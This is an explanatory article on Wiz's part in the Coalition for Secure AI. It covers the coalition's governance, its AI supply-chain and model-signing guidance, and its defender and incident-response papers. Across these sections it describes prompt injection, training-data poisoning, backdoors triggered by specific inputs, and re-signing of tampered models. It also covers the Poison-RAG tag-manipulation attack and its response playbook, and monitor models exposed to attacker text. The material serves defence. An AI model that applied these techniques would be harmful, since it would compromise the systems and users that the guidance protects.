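# Wiz in the Coalition for Secure AI under Assaf Rappaport

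## How the coalition began in July 2024 and why Wiz said it joined

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) is an industry project that publishes free guidance and software for protecting AI systems from attack. Fourteen organisations launched it on 18 July 2024 at the Aspen Security Forum, a yearly security policy conference in Colorado. OASIS Open, a non-profit standards consortium, hosts the project and sets its procedural rules. Wiz, which makes cloud security software, was one of the fourteen founding sponsors, which paid to support CoSAI from the start.

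Assaf Rappaport, Yinon Costica, Roy Reznik and Ami Luttwak founded Wiz in January 2020, with Rappaport as chief executive. Rappaport had earlier co-founded Adallom, another cloud security company, and sold it to Microsoft in 2015. He then ran Microsoft's research and development centre in Israel. Wiz's software checks what a customer runs on Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's cloud for weaknesses that an intruder could combine, such as a server that is open to the internet, has a known flaw and also holds a key to a sensitive database. Investors valued the company at $12 billion in May 2024, two months before CoSAI launched. Google has owned it since March 2026.

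### Google's framework and the launch

CoSAI grew out of work at Google. On 8 June 2023, Google released the Secure AI Framework (SAIF), a set of practices for protecting AI models from hacking, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google releases Secure AI Framework to help companies protect AI models* (2023). SAIF has six elements: extending existing security foundations to AI, including AI in threat detection, automating defences, applying controls consistently across platforms, adjusting those controls through constant testing, and assessing each AI system's risks within the business process it serves. Much of this is ordinary security practice applied to AI, and Google presented it that way, noting that companies could adapt their defences against SQL injection, an old attack in which hostile input reaches a database as a command.

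Google also wanted other companies involved and promised in 2023 to build a community around the framework. Adkins and Venables (2024) wrote in *Introducing the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) and founding member organizations* that Google had spent the year before the launch assembling the coalition.

Accounts differ on how far CoSAI was meant to advance SAIF. Google introduced it as a forum that would use the framework. The Coalition for Secure AI's *CoSAI Charter* (2024) kept the two separate and left Google to decide whether to contribute anything. Cisco, another founder, mentioned SAIF as an example of existing work that a member might contribute. The charter is the governing text, but Google's influence on it is easy to see. It repeats, in nearly the same words, the four AI-specific risks named in Google's 2023 announcement: theft of the model, poisoned training data, prompt injection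 and the extraction of confidential training data. David LaBianca, one of the two co-chairs of CoSAI's board, was the Google director responsible for SAIF. OASIS Open's *Google Donates Secure AI Framework (SAIF) Data to Coalition for Secure AI* (2025) records that Google contributed material in September 2025, including a map of AI security risks. The map is now one of CoSAI's tools.

OASIS Open (2024) listed two tiers of paying founders in its launch press release. Google, IBM, Intel, Microsoft, NVIDIA and PayPal were Premier Sponsors. Amazon, Anthropic, Cisco, Chainguard, Cohere, GenLab, OpenAI and Wiz were general sponsors. Wiz and Chainguard, which secures open-source software, were the only founders whose whole business was security.

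Their shared complaint was that developers faced a patchwork of inconsistent guidelines. To replace it they set up three workstreams, the name CoSAI gives to its working groups:

- Software supply chain security for AI systems, on how to establish where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with it. A Wiz engineer later co-led this group.
- Preparing defenders for a changing cybersecurity landscape, on what organisations should invest in as AI changes both attack and defence.
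- AI security governance, which was to produce a classification of risks and controls, a checklist, and a scorecard that a company could use to judge its own readiness.

The founders gave themselves until the end of 2024 to publish a preliminary survey in each area. They also promised to coordinate with older groups such as the Open Source Security Foundation and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, to avoid duplicating their work. CoSAI has since added a fourth workstream, on the secure design of AI agents.

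### How CoSAI makes decisions

Each sponsor has one voting representative on the Project Governing Board, which sets strategy, oversees the budget and approves official publications. The board also has one member from the Technical Steering Committee, the experts who oversee the workstreams, according to the Coalition for Secure AI's description of its governance. Premier Sponsors get no extra vote, so Wiz had the same formal say as Google or Microsoft.

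Wiz also paid little for that say, if the prices on the Coalition for Secure AI's *Join Us* page are a guide to 2024. By August 2026, a Premier Sponsor paid $70,000 a year, and a general sponsor with 500 to 1,999 employees, which covers Wiz's roughly 1,800 staff, paid $19,000. Such fees are trivial for a company worth billions and lower than the cost of senior staff's time, so paying them is weak evidence of commitment.

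In September 2024 Alon Schindel, Wiz's vice president of AI and threat research, represented the company on the coalition's board. He led the Wiz group responsible for threat detection, cloud risks, threat intelligence and AI research, and had previously worked on Microsoft's Defender security products. Wiz's choice of a research leader is at least consistent with an interest in the technical work. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Leadership Team* page listed 28 board members as of 18 September, twice the number of founding sponsors. Several of the newcomers, including HiddenLayer, Protect AI, Lasso Security and TrojAI, specialized in AI security.

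The coalition formed its Technical Steering Committee a month later. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Forms Technical Steering Committee* (2024), dated 15 October, named J.R. Rao of IBM and Akila Srinivasan of Anthropic as co-chairs. Under the coalition's governance rules, each founding sponsor chooses its own member of the committee, so Wiz did not have to win an election for a seat. The board also appoints members from outside the sponsors, at least two in total and at most one per workstream.

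The organisations that pay therefore hold most of the formal power, but any developer who signs a contributor agreement can write text or code for a workstream. Someone with no link to a sponsor can also become a maintainer, who reviews contributions and prepares releases. Wiz could have lent its engineers to CoSAI without paying anything.

### What CoSAI counts as AI security

The charter covers building, integrating, deploying and operating AI systems securely. The launch announcement named five kinds of risk:

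- Model theft: someone copies a proprietary model, for instance by stealing the file of numerical weights that defines it.
- Data poisoning: an attacker plants or alters training examples so that the model learns a fault of the attacker's choosing.
- Prompt injection: an attacker puts instructions into material that the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them against its operator's wishes.
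- Scaled abuse: people misuse an AI service in bulk, for example through thousands of automated accounts.
- Inference attacks: an outsider works out private information from a model or from its training process.

The charter distinguishes several attacks of the last kind. In membership inference, the attacker learns whether a particular record was in the training data. Model inversion reconstructs features of that data from the model's responses, and gradient inversion reconstructs them from the numerical updates that computers exchange during training.

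The founders' charter also excludes "content safety" from the coalition's scope. That category includes misinformation, hallucinations (false model output presented as fact), hateful or abusive content, and bias. The charter rules out the use of models to write malware or phishing messages too. It does not mention ethics by name, but most topics in AI ethics would fall outside the scope.

CoSAI's exclusion of malware seems odd when it has a workstream on attackers who use AI. The two are compatible if CoSAI helps organisations withstand such attacks and leaves others to decide what a model should refuse to write. In practice the division is less clear, because the defenders' workstream also plans to recommend ways to prevent abuse of public language models.

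Under OASIS Open's *Open Project Rules* (2021), a project's scope restricts which documents it can approve on the path to becoming a standard, while its statement of purpose is only informative. So a sponsor that wanted CoSAI to write a standard on bias would first have to get the charter amended.

### Wiz's stated reasons

Wiz gave its reasons for joining in a four-sentence statement in the launch press release by Ryan Kazanciyan, then its chief information security officer, responsible for protecting the company's own systems. Kazanciyan had previously been a security engineering lead at Meta, chief technology officer at the security company Tanium and a technical director at Mandiant, which investigates breaches, according to Wiz's announcement of the appointment. Google, Cisco and Chainguard each published a post about the launch. No such post from Wiz has come to light, so the statement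 is its only known explanation for joining.

Kazanciyan began the statement by writing that AI adoption had risen sharply, as cloud adoption once did, "while governance and security must play catch up." Wiz believed in helping organisations use AI's power and stay secure, Kazanciyan added, and "that belief is driving our participation in CoSAI." The rest of the statement expresses goodwill towards the other sponsors and optimism about the future.

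Wiz's reason for joining was, nearly word for word, the reason it had given customers to buy its first AI security product eight months earlier. SiliconANGLE's *Wiz adds AI security to its cloud protection line* (2023) reported that launch on 16 November 2023. In Wiz's press release for the product, Costica had already made the same comparison between AI adoption and the cloud of several years before, with nearly everyone using it and very few organisations having a process to govern it. The release also included the phrase "transformative power" to describe AI, which Kazanciyan used again for CoSAI.

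Wiz had some evidence for the first half of the claim. In a post about the product, it reported that its researchers had found over 62% of organisations using at least one AI cloud service. The post gave no figure for the second half, that very few had a process to govern AI. It described developers who bring in AI services without telling their security team, a practice the industry calls shadow AI, and cited a case in which Wiz researchers discovered that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of data.

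The cloud comparison works best for cases like that one. Exposed data is a familiar cloud problem, as are unencrypted services and systems that nobody has listed, and the people who exposed the data in this case happened to work on AI. The comparison is a poorer guide to prompt injection or data poisoning, which exploit how a model learns and responds and would still be possible on a perfectly configured server. CoSAI took on both kinds of problem, but Kazanciyan's explanation fits the familiar cloud problems much better.

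Kazanciyan presented security as something that lets organisations use AI. Neither he nor any of the other founders suggested that organisations should adopt AI more slowly until security had caught up. Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, said that common standards would encourage wider adoption.

Anthropic gave different reasons for joining. Jason Clinton, its chief information security officer, described it as a safety-focused organisation whose mission had always included building secure models, and he hoped the coalition would encourage safe AI development. Clinton was speaking for a company with its own models to protect, and his use of "safety" may well be wider than CoSAI's charter allows. Kazanciyan's statement for Wiz did not mention safety and falls well within the charter's scope.

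Chainguard's case is the closest to Wiz's. Its co-founder Kim Lewandowski complained of inconsistent guidelines and offered the company's expertise. In *Chainguard joins Coalition for Secure AI with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic*, on the company's site, Trychon compared the rush into generative AI with the early days of open-source software. Each of the two pure security companies among the founders thus likened AI to the field it already sold protection for. Trychon was far more specific than Kazanciyan, who named no workstream and promised no particular contribution. Chainguard's founders had helped to create SLSA, a framework for documenting how software was built, and the company expected to play a central part in extending it to AI models. The post ended with an invitation to sign up for Chainguard's courses on AI security.

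Amazon said nearly the opposite of Wiz. Paul Vixie, a deputy chief information security officer at its cloud business, said that Amazon's AI infrastructure had had security features built in "from day one", and that Amazon looked forward to working on the standards the industry needed. A cloud provider has every reason to say that its services are secure, just as a company that checks how customers have set up those services has reason to say that security is lagging. Both statements can be true, since a secure service can still leak data if a customer sets it up carelessly.

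### What Wiz stood to gain

By July 2024 Wiz had AI security software to sell to anyone who agreed with Kazanciyan. The software listed the AI services, libraries and tools a customer was running and checked their settings against a baseline, flagging, for example, an Amazon machine-learning service with no encryption. It also found sensitive training data and traced the routes an attacker might take to reach it.

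CoSAI's plans overlapped with this product in several ways. The supply-chain workstream was to track what AI applications consist of, which is close to what an inventory records, and the governance workstream was to produce a checklist of controls, some of which software can check automatically. Wiz may have had a commercial motive for joining, because public guidance on keeping inventories and checking controls will lead some companies to look for tools like those Wiz sells. Wiz has not said this, and the overlap is the only evidence for it.

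The benefits of sponsorship support the same conclusion. Since technical participation is free, Wiz paid for a vote on the board, a say in the steering committee and publicity. The coalition's list of benefits, as it stood in 2026, includes a logo on the website, the chance for executives to appear in press releases, and help in attracting potential customers. If the terms were similar in 2024, Kazanciyan's statement was one of those benefits. Wiz may also have had a defensive reason to join, though this too is an inference. Rival AI security companies joined the board within two months, and a vendor that stayed out would have left them to shape the vocabulary that customers use.

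Some facts suggest that Wiz's reasons for joining were not purely commercial. CoSAI publishes its documents and code under licences that let anyone reuse them, including Wiz's competitors, and a general guide to AI risks helps organisations that never buy anything from Wiz. The fee also helps pay for the administration that this free work depends on. Commercial and public-interest motives were probably hard to separate even inside the company, because people who have spent years finding exposed databases tend both to believe that organisations need better controls and to sell them.

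Wiz's stake in AI security has grown since then. By November 2026, the title of its home page included "AI Cybersecurity for All Your Cloud and AI Applications". That month the company launched an agent that finds hidden AI risks in businesses, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz AI Security Agent Launches to Find Hidden Enterprise AI Risks* (2026).

### Rappaport's public remarks

Rappaport has made no known public remarks about CoSAI. This means little, because none of the fourteen people who spoke for the founders in the press release had the title of chief executive. Most were security or engineering leaders, so Kazanciyan was a natural choice to speak for Wiz.

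On 15 July 2024, three days before the launch, Fortune (2024) reported an on-stage interview in which Rappaport called the security market "too fragmented" and predicted that companies in it would combine. CoSAI's founders also used the word "fragmented", but they were describing the guidance available to developers, and shared guidelines do not reduce the number of vendors.

In the same interview, Rappaport declined to discuss reports that Google's parent company was in advanced talks to buy Wiz for $23 billion. Google's chief executive had first written to him in March 2024 (Lev-Ram, 2025), so Google was pursuing Wiz while assembling the coalition. No source connects the two efforts, and twelve other organisations accepted Google's invitation without news reports that Google was in talks to buy them.

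Rappaport was already associated with AI security when Wiz joined CoSAI in 2024, mostly because of what others had written. Rappaport appeared on a Forbes cover for *The Wizard of Wiz* (2023) as "AI's new top cop". Rappaport's 2026 post, *Wiz’s First 6 Months as Part of Google*, had a subtitle about "redefining security for the AI era", but it is not evidence of what Rappaport thought of the coalition in 2024.

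## Securing the AI supply chain: the work a Wiz engineer co-led

Wiz's clearest documented contribution to CoSAI is the work of Andre Elizondo, who co-led the workstream on software supply chain security with Matt Maloney of Cohere. Elizondo is a principal solutions engineer at Wiz, where he helps customers secure their AI systems from development to production, according to his All Things Open speaker page for a 2025 conference. He previously worked at Datadog, Adobe and Chef.

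The workstream published two papers in 2025. CoSAI's board approved *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* on 12 June. It was the coalition's first survey of the kind the founders had promised by the end of 2024. *Signing ML Artifacts* followed on 29 September. It explains how to attach a cryptographic signature to a model so that users can check who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since.

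Both papers list Elizondo, Maloney and Jay White of Microsoft as workstream leads. Elizondo is the only person from Wiz in the survey's credits, while the signing paper also names Barak Sharoni of Wiz as one of eight contributors. Nobody from Wiz edited either paper. Mihai Maruseac and John Stone of Google edited both, and the other editors came from HiddenLayer, NVIDIA and Thomson Reuters. The credits do not show who wrote which passage, so they give no basis for attributing any particular idea to Wiz.

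Google's influence is easier to trace. Maruseac co-wrote the company's white paper on the same subject, *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* (Chaudhuri, Dasgupta et al., 2024), which came out three months before CoSAI launched and argued for tamper-proof records of how each model was made. Chainguard, which had expected a central part in this work, is not credited in either paper. Wiz had made no specific commitment at the launch, but one of its engineers went on to co-lead the workstream.

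### Four parts of the supply chain

CoSAI divides the AI supply chain into data, models, applications and infrastructure. The survey goes through all four twice, for organisations that build a model and for those that bring in someone else's, with tables of threats and controls. This is one example from each part:

| Part | Threat | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Someone alters training examples so that the model learns a fault | Record where the data came from and every change to it, and limit who can edit it |
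| Model | An insider changes the finished model's weights in storage | Restrict access to stored models and sign them |
| Application | A program loads a file in a format that can run hidden code | Ban unsafe formats and scan for them |
| Infrastructure | A weakness in a hosting service exposes many customers' models at once | Examine how the provider separates customers and ask for its penetration test reports |

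Ordinary software checks can miss altered weights because a reviewer cannot read them as they would a conventional program's instructions. A scanner can compare a program's components with a list of known flaws, but a model's behaviour is spread across a vast number of weights that mean little individually. Poisoned data is even harder to notice because it leaves the training code unchanged.

Testing the finished model may not help either. An attacker can train in a backdoor that responds only to a particular input, and the model will behave normally in every test that omits that input. CoSAI also describes an insider who alters a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and then forces training to restart from it. If a developer draws 80% of the training data from trusted sources and 5% from forums, someone who quietly changes those figures can change what the model learns. CoSAI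 recommends protecting the record of these proportions cryptographically.

In OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Welcomes Palo Alto Networks and Snyk* (2025), Elizondo praised the survey for showing "where traditional controls fall short". In its own summary, CoSAI (2025) went further, saying that traditional security controls "cannot protect AI systems". The survey doesn't support that. Most of the controls in its tables are traditional ones, such as access limits, two-person code review and prompt software updates, applied to datasets and weights. Chaudhuri and colleagues had argued that existing measures could be adapted "without reinventing the wheel", which seems closer to the truth. Elizondo's milder wording is defensible, because access limits and signatures can stop people from tampering with a model but cannot show that it was sound in the first place.

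The survey is more useful as a checklist than as a plan because it does not rank its threats by likelihood or cost. A small security team would have to decide where to begin, although CoSAI's summary suggests starting with data records and model signing. The published version also still contains a placeholder where a reference should be.

### Wiz's research with Hugging Face

Wiz's researchers had already found two of these problems together in a real service. Hugging Face runs the leading site for sharing AI models and also lets people try those models on its own computers. Wiz published research on weaknesses in that service on 4 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Wiz Discovers Flaws in GenAI Models Enabling Customer Data Theft*.

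The main risk came from pickle, a common Python file format that can run code when a program opens the file. Wiz reported that its researchers uploaded a model that ran their code inside Hugging Face's systems when the service loaded it, and that they could then have reached other customers' private models. They also found that a shared system for building applications did not properly separate customers from one another. Hugging Face already scanned pickle files and labelled the dangerous ones, but it still let users run them because so many developers depended on the format.

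The remedy was mostly to isolate the models. Wiz recommended running untrusted models in an isolated environment and restricting access to internal systems. Hugging Face reported that it had resolved all the issues and further separated the areas where models run. It kept pickle as a compromise while promoting Safetensors, a format designed as a secure alternative. Hugging Face had also become a Wiz customer, so the research benefited Wiz commercially as well as making the platform safer.

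Google's white paper links to Wiz's post in its description of Hugging Face's work with security researchers against malicious models. CoSAI's survey lists both kinds of weakness, unsafe file formats and poor separation between customers, but doesn't mention Wiz's research. Signing models would have done little here, because a malicious user can sign a malicious model and a public site accepts uploads from almost anyone.

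### How model signing works

Signing deals with a narrower problem, which is whether the model someone is about to run is the one its producer released. It relies on hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different hash. The procedure that CoSAI recommends has five steps:

1. The producer calculates a hash for each file in the model.
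2. The producer lists the files and their hashes in a document called a manifest.
3. The producer signs the manifest and publishes the signature alongside the model.
4. The user checks that the signature is valid and belongs to someone the user trusts.
5. The user recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest. The model passes only if all of them match.

A model usually consists of several files, such as weights, settings and the tokenizer (which splits text into units the model can process), so signing a single manifest is simpler than signing each file. Hashing the files individually lets a computer work on several at once, which matters for very large models. CoSAI advises producers to sign as early as possible, ideally when training ends, because an insider could alter the model between training and publication. Users should check the model right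 after downloading it and, ideally, again just before loading it.

An attacker who steals a long-lived signing key can sign malicious files in its owner's name. One alternative is Sigstore, a free signing service that issues short-lived certificates tied to a person's or organisation's login. CoSAI recommends the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) format, which works with either Sigstore or conventional keys. OMS comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, where Maruseac chairs the model signing project. CoSAI's recommendation was therefore not independent of the people who built the format, although the paper compares it with several alternatives.

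A signature can also vouch for more than the files themselves. CoSAI calls a signed statement about a model an attestation, and distinguishes three kinds of claim that it can carry:

- Integrity: this model has this hash, so any later change will show.
- Provenance: the producer made this model by a particular process from particular inputs.
- Other properties: for example, the model achieved a certain score on a named test.

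Provenance claims are the link to SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), the software documentation framework that Chainguard's founders helped to create. Chaudhuri and colleagues contrast SLSA with a software bill of materials, which lists a product's components. Signed provenance covers the components and how they were put together. For an AI model, the components include the training datasets.

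CoSAI's *Mission and Scope* lists extending SLSA to AI models among the workstream's original tasks. The two papers leave it unfinished. The survey defers it to later discussion, and the signing paper mainly explains how an SLSA record could refer to a whole model by a single hash.

CoSAI describes three levels of maturity for organisations that adopt signing. At level 1, a producer signs the finished model so that users can detect changes. Level 2 links signatures, so a company that adapts another firm's model can point to the signed original. At level 3, attestations contain structured information about how the model was developed, and software applies the user's rules automatically, for instance by rejecting any model trained on data the user does not trust. Suppliers and customers will often be at different levels, so a level 3 system must also handle models that have only a basic signature.

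### An invented example

Suppose that a developer publishes a model for sorting hospital letters. This example is invented, and its hashes are shortened to four characters. The model consists of three files, and the developer signs a manifest of their hashes. Someone then breaks into the download site and alters the weights. A hospital downloads the model and runs the check:

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash the hospital calculates | Result |
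|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 7c1e | e09b | Does not match |
| Settings | 42af | 42af | Matches |
| Tokenizer | b830 | b830 | Matches |

The signature is still valid because the intruder left the manifest alone, but the altered weights make the whole check fail. The hospital learns that the weights have changed since the developer signed them, but not who changed them or whether the change is harmful. A corrupted download would give the same result.

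The intruder might try to hide this by writing the new hash into the manifest, but then the developer's signature would no longer be valid. A cleverer intruder would sign the new manifest with a different key. Every hash would match and the signature would be valid, but it would belong to the wrong person. Software that accepts any valid signature would let this model through, which is why CoSAI tells users to first decide whose signatures they trust.

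The check also covers only the files in the manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes how developers commonly sign the weights but leave out templates and other supporting files, which an attacker can then alter. Signing and checking the entire release, as CoSAI recommends, prevents the attack studied there, but developers on open model-sharing sites rarely do it.

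### What signing cannot catch

If someone had poisoned the hospital model's training data, the developer would have hashed and signed the poisoned weights, and every check would have passed. CoSAI acknowledges that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, and tells producers to test their models as well.

A trusted signer can also make a false claim, such as reporting a test score that the model never achieved. CoSAI says users can then reduce their trust in that signer. Each organisation sets its own rules about whom to believe, so it can react without waiting for a central authority. The signature ties the false claim to an identity, which makes the claim harder to disown.

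This is a reasonable answer, but it only helps after someone has discovered the falsehood. That may take a long time because, according to CoSAI's survey, a poisoned model can behave normally until a particular input sets it off. Dropping a signer may also be expensive if a company has built its products on that signer's models. The threat of losing customers should discourage careless or dishonest claims, but it cannot protect the first people who rely on a false one.

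CoSAI overstates its case in places. In the signing paper, it tells producers that better control over their models makes them "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature can help show that a producer released a particular file, but a court could still find that the producer had tested it badly.

Another gap involves quantized copies of models, which store the weights with less precision to save memory. Many people who run models on their own computers use these copies. Third parties often make them, so the original producer's signature does not cover them. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined 198 of the most downloaded collections of quantized files on Hugging Face. None recorded enough about how the files were made for an outsider to reproduce them exactly.

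The files themselves were often reproducible. Liu and Tsai tested four of the collections. After supplying two missing details, a compiler setting and the exact recipe for compressing each part of the model, they recreated seven of eight files bit for bit on a standard PC processor. Publishers could therefore close much of the gap by recording a few more details.

CoSAI's level 2 would link a compressed copy to its signed original, but the link would still depend on the honesty of whoever made the copy. Liu and Tsai point out that a dishonest converter can validly sign a file it has altered. Reproducing the copy from the original and comparing the hashes would expose the alteration, but not a fault that was already in the original.

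### Who signs models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* explains that the catalogue marks signed models with a badge and that users can check them with free software. This is good evidence that a large publisher can make signing routine. NVIDIA is also the only case study in CoSAI's signing paper, and one of the paper's editors worked for NVIDIA.

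CoSAI cannot take much credit for NVIDIA's decision, which came six months before the signing paper. The software also has a separate history. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the OpenSSF tool on 4 April 2025. The specification followed that June, and staff at Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA announced it in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues). They thanked the CoSAI community and several companies, though not Wiz, and planned to work with the coalition on adding information such as training data sources to the format.

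Google has tried signing models on Kaggle, its site for sharing datasets and models. The trial system signed each model automatically during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, so authors did not have to manage keys. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) lists Kaggle among the sites that have integrated OMS, but calls the work an experiment and a prototype.

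Ease of use matters because an earlier option attracted few users. Hugging Face let developers sign their changes with GPG, an older encryption tool that requires them to manage their own keys. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed changes in only 132 of 63,182 model collections, or 0.21%. That figure predates OMS and concerns a different kind of signature, so it is a poor guide to current use. There are now many models to cover, with around 2.1 million hosted on Hugging Face in January 2026, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026).

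By mid-2026, checking signatures lagged behind creating them. Kliukovkin (2026) wrote in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* that enforcement when a service downloads a model "remains manual". Red Hat, which sells open-source software to businesses, ships a tool that can check signatures before a model starts, but operators have to tell it which models to check. Kliukovkin proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used system for running models, and the proposal was still under review in July. The check need not slow delivery much if hashes are calculated during the download, which added less than 0.1% to delivery time in Kliukovkin's tests. A separate check afterwards added up to 53%.

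## Preparing defenders for attacks on and with AI

Signatures and provenance records help an organisation keep tampered models out. CoSAI's workstream on preparing defenders deals with the attacks that get through anyway. Defenders are the people who detect, investigate and respond to attacks.

In its 2024 charter, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) asked this workstream to identify the investments organisations need to counter the hacking abilities of current and future AI models. Those investments were to grow as models became better at attacking. CoSAI has since widened the task to cover AI use by businesses, attackers and defenders, and has kept the idea of scaling investment.

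A bank could face all three kinds of use at once. If it runs a customer-service chatbot, it has to protect the chatbot from people trying to trick it. It may also use AI to sort security alerts and help protect its other systems. Criminals may use AI to look for flaws in the bank's ordinary software, a risk it would face even if it used no AI itself.

The workstream had published two papers by mid-2026, both mainly about the chatbot problem. Neither paper explains how a security budget should change when a new model turns out to be better at hacking, although that was the original assignment.

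### The July 2025 paper

CoSAI's board approved the coalition's *Preparing Defenders of AI Systems, V 1.0* (2025) on 14 July 2025. It addresses security leaders, who decide what to fund, and the engineers, monitoring teams, compliance staff and red teams who do the work. Red teams attack their own organisation's systems to find weaknesses.

The paper's main technical argument is that AI breaks the old security rule of keeping instructions separate from data. A conventional database can store a customer's letter without treating it as a command, but a language model reads the letter and its operator's instructions as one stream of text, which makes prompt injection possible. Models also give different answers to the same question, and some of their weaknesses appear only in use.

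CoSAI reviewed the main existing frameworks with these differences in mind and found something missing in each:

| Framework | What it offers | What CoSAI found missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework, from the US standards agency NIST | A structure for governing AI risks | Practical ways to reduce them |
| ATLAS, from the non-profit MITRE | A catalogue of more than 80 attack techniques | Matching countermeasures |
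| Top 10 for LLMs, from the software security group OWASP | Advice that a team can apply at once | AI systems other than language models |
| Zero Trust Maturity Model, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA | A way to control access without trusting any user by default | Any recommendations on AI |

The paper then sets defenders six tasks:

- Look for threats at every stage of an AI system's life, including what data a supplier used to adjust the model.
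- Log more, and write response plans for AI failures.
- Control how models and agent software enter the organisation.
- Decide who answers for an AI system's bad decisions.
- Give AI agents their own identities and limited permissions.
- Use AI for defence, starting with low-risk jobs.

The paper closes with four areas for investment: an inventory of AI systems, incident response and monitoring designed for AI, methods for working out how an attack on AI might unfold, and zero-trust controls suited to autonomous software. In OASIS Open's announcement, the workstream's leads described the paper as "prioritizing critical investments". But the paper doesn't rank the four areas or estimate their cost, so it gives little help to a security leader who can afford only one.

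CoSAI complains that existing frameworks leave teams to improvise between broad goals and technical detail. Much of its own advice has the same fault. "Establish clear accountability for AI-driven decisions" is sensible, but it doesn't help a company work out who should be accountable. The advice on logging and containment is more concrete, and the workstream's second paper develops it.

CoSAI warns that each new AI tool used for defence gives attackers another target. A model that reads security logs could leak them, or an attacker could plant false entries to mislead it. CoSAI therefore suggests starting with tasks such as adding background information to alerts, where a person checks the result. *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) supports the warning, reporting that researchers at the AI Now Institute had built an exploit showing how common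 AI security tools could backfire. The exploit was a proof of concept, so it shows that such an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often such attacks happen.

### What counts as an AI incident

OASIS Open announced the second paper on 18 November 2025, together with the one on model signing, in OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025). CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) adapts NIST's general guidance on incidents to AI and sorts AI incidents into five groups:

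- Data: someone poisons, leaks or alters the data a system uses.
- Model: someone steals a model, extracts private training data from it or hides a backdoor in it.
- Deployment: a prompt injection or jailbreak succeeds, or an agent does something unexpected.
- Infrastructure: an intruder breaks into the systems that run the model, or overloads them.
- User interaction: someone uses a model to write malware or phishing messages, or exploits its mistakes.

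The document's examples range very widely. CoSAI's example of a "rogue" agent is one that closes a curtain when a user says "thanks". A separate list in the executive summary adds algorithmic bias, deepfakes and gradual loss of accuracy. According to an appendix, however, several of the examples, including bias and phishing, are outside the coalition's scope.

CoSAI had no settled definition of an AI incident to adopt. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) was still quoting OWASP's judgement from July 2025 that no widely accepted one existed. A broad list at least makes it less likely that nobody follows up a report of something odd. But each organisation will have to decide which of these incidents its security team should handle, since people trained to trace intruders may be ill-suited to investigating a biased model.

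### What to record and how the response differs

CoSAI wants organisations to log the full text of each prompt and response, along with the time, the user or machine behind the request, and the model's version. It also wants them to record which documents the system looked up and which outside tools it used, with a session number linking these records. Response times and the amount of text processed can reveal someone querying a model in bulk to copy it.

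Investigators need the original output because running the same prompt again can produce a different answer. But full logs also capture the personal or confidential information that prompts often contain, so CoSAI recommends privacy controls and tells organisations to decide during system design how long they will keep the data.

Detection relies on different signals than ordinary security work does. Conventional tools monitor network traffic and program behaviour, where a prompt injection may look like a normal request. CoSAI suggests using language models to flag suspicious conversations for people to review. Those models also need protection, because they read the attacker's text.

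Containment is harder when an attack consists of words. Disconnecting an infected laptop doesn't help if the harmful instruction is in a document that a chatbot reads. Depending on the system, defenders might filter prompts, clear the model's stored memory, quarantine a data source or return to an earlier version of the model. To contain an agent, CoSAI recommends disabling its tools. Speed matters most with the highly autonomous agents described in CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), which operate without human supervision.

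Recovery takes longer to confirm for a compromised model than for an infected computer. After removing malware, a team can check that the computer is clean, but it has to test a model's behaviour over time. CoSAI also tells defenders to work out which decisions the compromised model influenced and to notify the people affected. For example, if the model approved expenses for a month, someone has to review all the expenses from that period.

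### Following a poisoned catalogue

One of the framework's cases, Poison-RAG, shows how these stages fit together. It comes from research on systems that recommend products or other items. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches a collection of reference material and gives the results to a language model to use in its answer. The search relies on an index that represents each item's meaning as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings.

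The attacker can shift an item's position in the index by changing only its tags, such as "waterproof" or "for children", without touching its title or description. The attacker needs permission to edit tags and the ability to see the results, but no access to the model. In CoSAI's shopping example, a company uses false tags to make a rival's products harder to find.

CoSAI's playbook, a prepared set of steps for one kind of incident, goes as follows:

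1. Software checks new tags for meanings that don't fit the item and for their likely effect on its visibility.
2. If a tag looks suspicious, the defenders remove the item from the index for the time being.
3. They alert the team responsible for tags.
4. A person reviews the tags and corrects or deletes the false ones.
5. The defenders rebuild the index from the corrected items.
6. They record the incident.

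The second step removes the product from the index, which is what an attacker trying to hide a popular product wants. CoSAI reports that hiding popular items was easier than promoting obscure ones, so this attack is the more likely to succeed. Restoring the last trusted set of tags would often be better.

The playbook also leaves out some of CoSAI's general advice. It has no step for copying the index before changing it, even though changes could destroy evidence, and no step for finding out who saw the manipulated results. It also doesn't specify how the tag-checking software should distinguish a bad tag from an unusual one.

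CoSAI presents its playbooks in CACAO, an OASIS format that lets security software run their steps automatically. The Poison-RAG playbook doesn't follow the format as the framework describes it, because it uses a playbook type ("incident-response") and a step type ("decision") that are missing from the framework's lists. A team could use the playbook as a template but would probably have to rewrite it before software could run it.

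### Whether the guidance helps

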